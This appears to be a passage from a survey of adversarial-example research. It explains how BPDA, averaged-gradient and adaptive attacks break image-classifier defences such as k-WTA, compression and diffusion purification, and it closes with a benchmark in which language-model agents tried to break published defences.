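Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a defence that they thought BPDA could not break. In a standard network, an activation function called ReLU sets every negative activation to zero. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) function instead keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

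Suppose a layer's activations are 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, and k = 2. The layer keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. If a neuron in the next layer has weights 1, 5, −5 and 1, it receives 0.90 + 4.00 = 4.90. If the third activation then rises by 0.02, to 0.81, it replaces the second, and the neuron receives 0.90 − 4.05 = −3.15. The gradient at the original activations does not reflect this jump, because the derivative with respect to the third activation is zero until it becomes one of the two largest.

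A kNN classifier is constant between its jumps, but a k-WTA network is linear between them, so it has a gradient there. Xiao and colleagues prove that in wide layers even small changes to the input almost always change which activations survive, so the gradient is valid only within a very small region. They knew of no smooth approximation to the network and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

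Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the network's output near a clean image, they saw flat stretches separated by jumps, even for perturbations that changed the input by less than 0.1%.

They therefore estimated the gradient from 20,000 random points around the input, spread about as widely as the attack's budget, and used the average for each of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 out of 255, the results were:

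| Network | Clean accuracy | Original attacks | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the original figure in the last row as 50.0%.) As with thermometer encoding, the defence undid the benefit of adversarial training.

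It isn't entirely clear what Tramèr and colleagues averaged. They propose finite differences, which compare the loss at different points, but their formula averages the network's own gradients. The difference could matter, as in the rounding example, where the true derivative is zero at almost every point and so averages to zero. Comparing the scores at 0.20 and 0.40 instead gives a slope of (−0.05 + 0.2375) / 0.2, or about 0.94, because the score jumps between them. Averaging gradients can still work for k-WTA, because its linear pieces have nonzero slopes.

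The attack takes a lot of computation, about two million evaluations per image. But Athalye and colleagues argue that making adversarial examples slower to compute does not make a defence more robust.

### Why a neighbour vote needs a new loss

The identity function works for rounding and JPEG compression because their output is an image close to the input. To change the output in some way, the attack therefore has to change the input in roughly the same way. If g also inverted the image, turning x into 1 − x before rounding, the identity function would give the derivative the wrong sign and the attack would move away from class B.

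BPDA can't use the identity function to approximate a neighbour vote, because the vote's input and output have different sizes. A kNN classifier on MNIST, for example, takes 784 pixel values and returns one label, or at most ten vote shares. BPDA can still work in its general form, but the attacker first needs a smooth function that relates the pixels to the vote. The guide-sample losses and the learned imitations of the vote provide such functions. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack also resembles BPDA, because it combines a smooth loss with regular checks of the real classifier.

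Dubey and colleagues' web-image defence falls between the two cases because its search returns images. Their attack uses the neighbours' loss gradients, which roughly amounts to treating the search as the identity function. This is a poor approximation because the neighbours do not move with the input.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. In 2017 hardly anyone tested a new defence this way, but by 2020 almost everyone did. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 of the defences they chose from three leading conferences. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The researchers didn't drop any defence after seeing the results, but theyachose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general.

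More recent tests of image compression show how much depends on the function used in the backward pass. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compressed and restored ImageNet images before passing them to a classifier. They attacked the combination with PGD, using the compressor's own gradient (or a smooth version of JPEG), BPDA with the identity function, or BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor. With ten steps and a budget of 8 out of 255, the accuracies were:

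| Compressor | No attack | Own gradient | Identity | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

An attack on the classifier that ignored the compressor cut accuracy to 27.16%, whereas an attack using Hyperprior's own gradient made the compressor look like a nearly perfect defence. This difference is the second warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector, the attack did about as badly as before, so the gradient contained almost no useful information.

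The identity function was the weakest of the three options against HiFiC and CRDR. These compressors generate plausible detail to replace what compression removed, which makes the images realistic but probably also makes them differ from the input in ways that the identity function does not capture.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction makes a classifier more robust and does not just mask its gradient. CRDR's high-realism setting kept more accuracy than its low-realism setting throughout their tests, but most of the tests used only ten attack steps. In a test on 5,000 images, 400 steps reduced the high-realism accuracy from 24.36% to 6.46%, and it was still falling slowly between 200 and 400 steps. Realism slows the attack, but it is uncertain how much robustness would remain after a longer one. When Räber and colleagues added CRDR to 11 adversarially trained classifiers,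 all 11 became less accurate.

Attacks on spiking neural networks depend even more on the choice of backward function. A spiking neuron sends a signal only when its input crosses a threshold, so even training needs a substitute derivative. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven substitutes and found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore tries several substitutes on each input until one succeeds, and warns that reusing the one from training can make a network look robust when it isn't.

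Researchers sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a successful BPDA attack. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input before classifying it. It finds that BPDA with the identity function sharply reduces their accuracy, but still calls them inherently robust to gradient-based white-box attacks. BPDA is itself such an attack, so the claim holds only for attacks that use the masked gradient.

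A BPDA attack can also be too weak. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) again proposes bit-depth reduction, for malware detection. BPDA combined with EOT succeeded in 31.5% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign of real robustness. But they allowed the attack at most 50 queries, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps.

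Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also clean an image before classification. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, Kassis and colleagues found that these defences had been returning incorrect gradients, and corrected them in an attack called DiffBreak. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), a version of DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion defences to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This version limits how different the image looks rather than an ℓp norm, so the result is not comparable with those at 8 out of 255. The defence proposed in *TARO* did much better, but DiffBreak predates it and could not have been designed for it.

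A defence can pass standard tests and still fail. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with up to 200 PGD steps, budgets from 2/255 to 64/255, and AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, which can together reveal several of the warning signs. But the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence had also done well against AutoAttack, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that masked gradients had made it look more robust than it was.

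The same mistake has appeared in privacy research, where an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that some defences change the gradients the attack relies on, and that simple adaptations of the attack recover much more private information.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language-model agents to break 51 implementations of published defences. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its original value. The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of the 51, but models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so this figure is out of date. The agent got 31 of the defences to run in a suitable form but made only 22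 of them differentiable. In almost all the other cases, it failed because the defence contained a non-differentiable step with no obvious smooth replacement.
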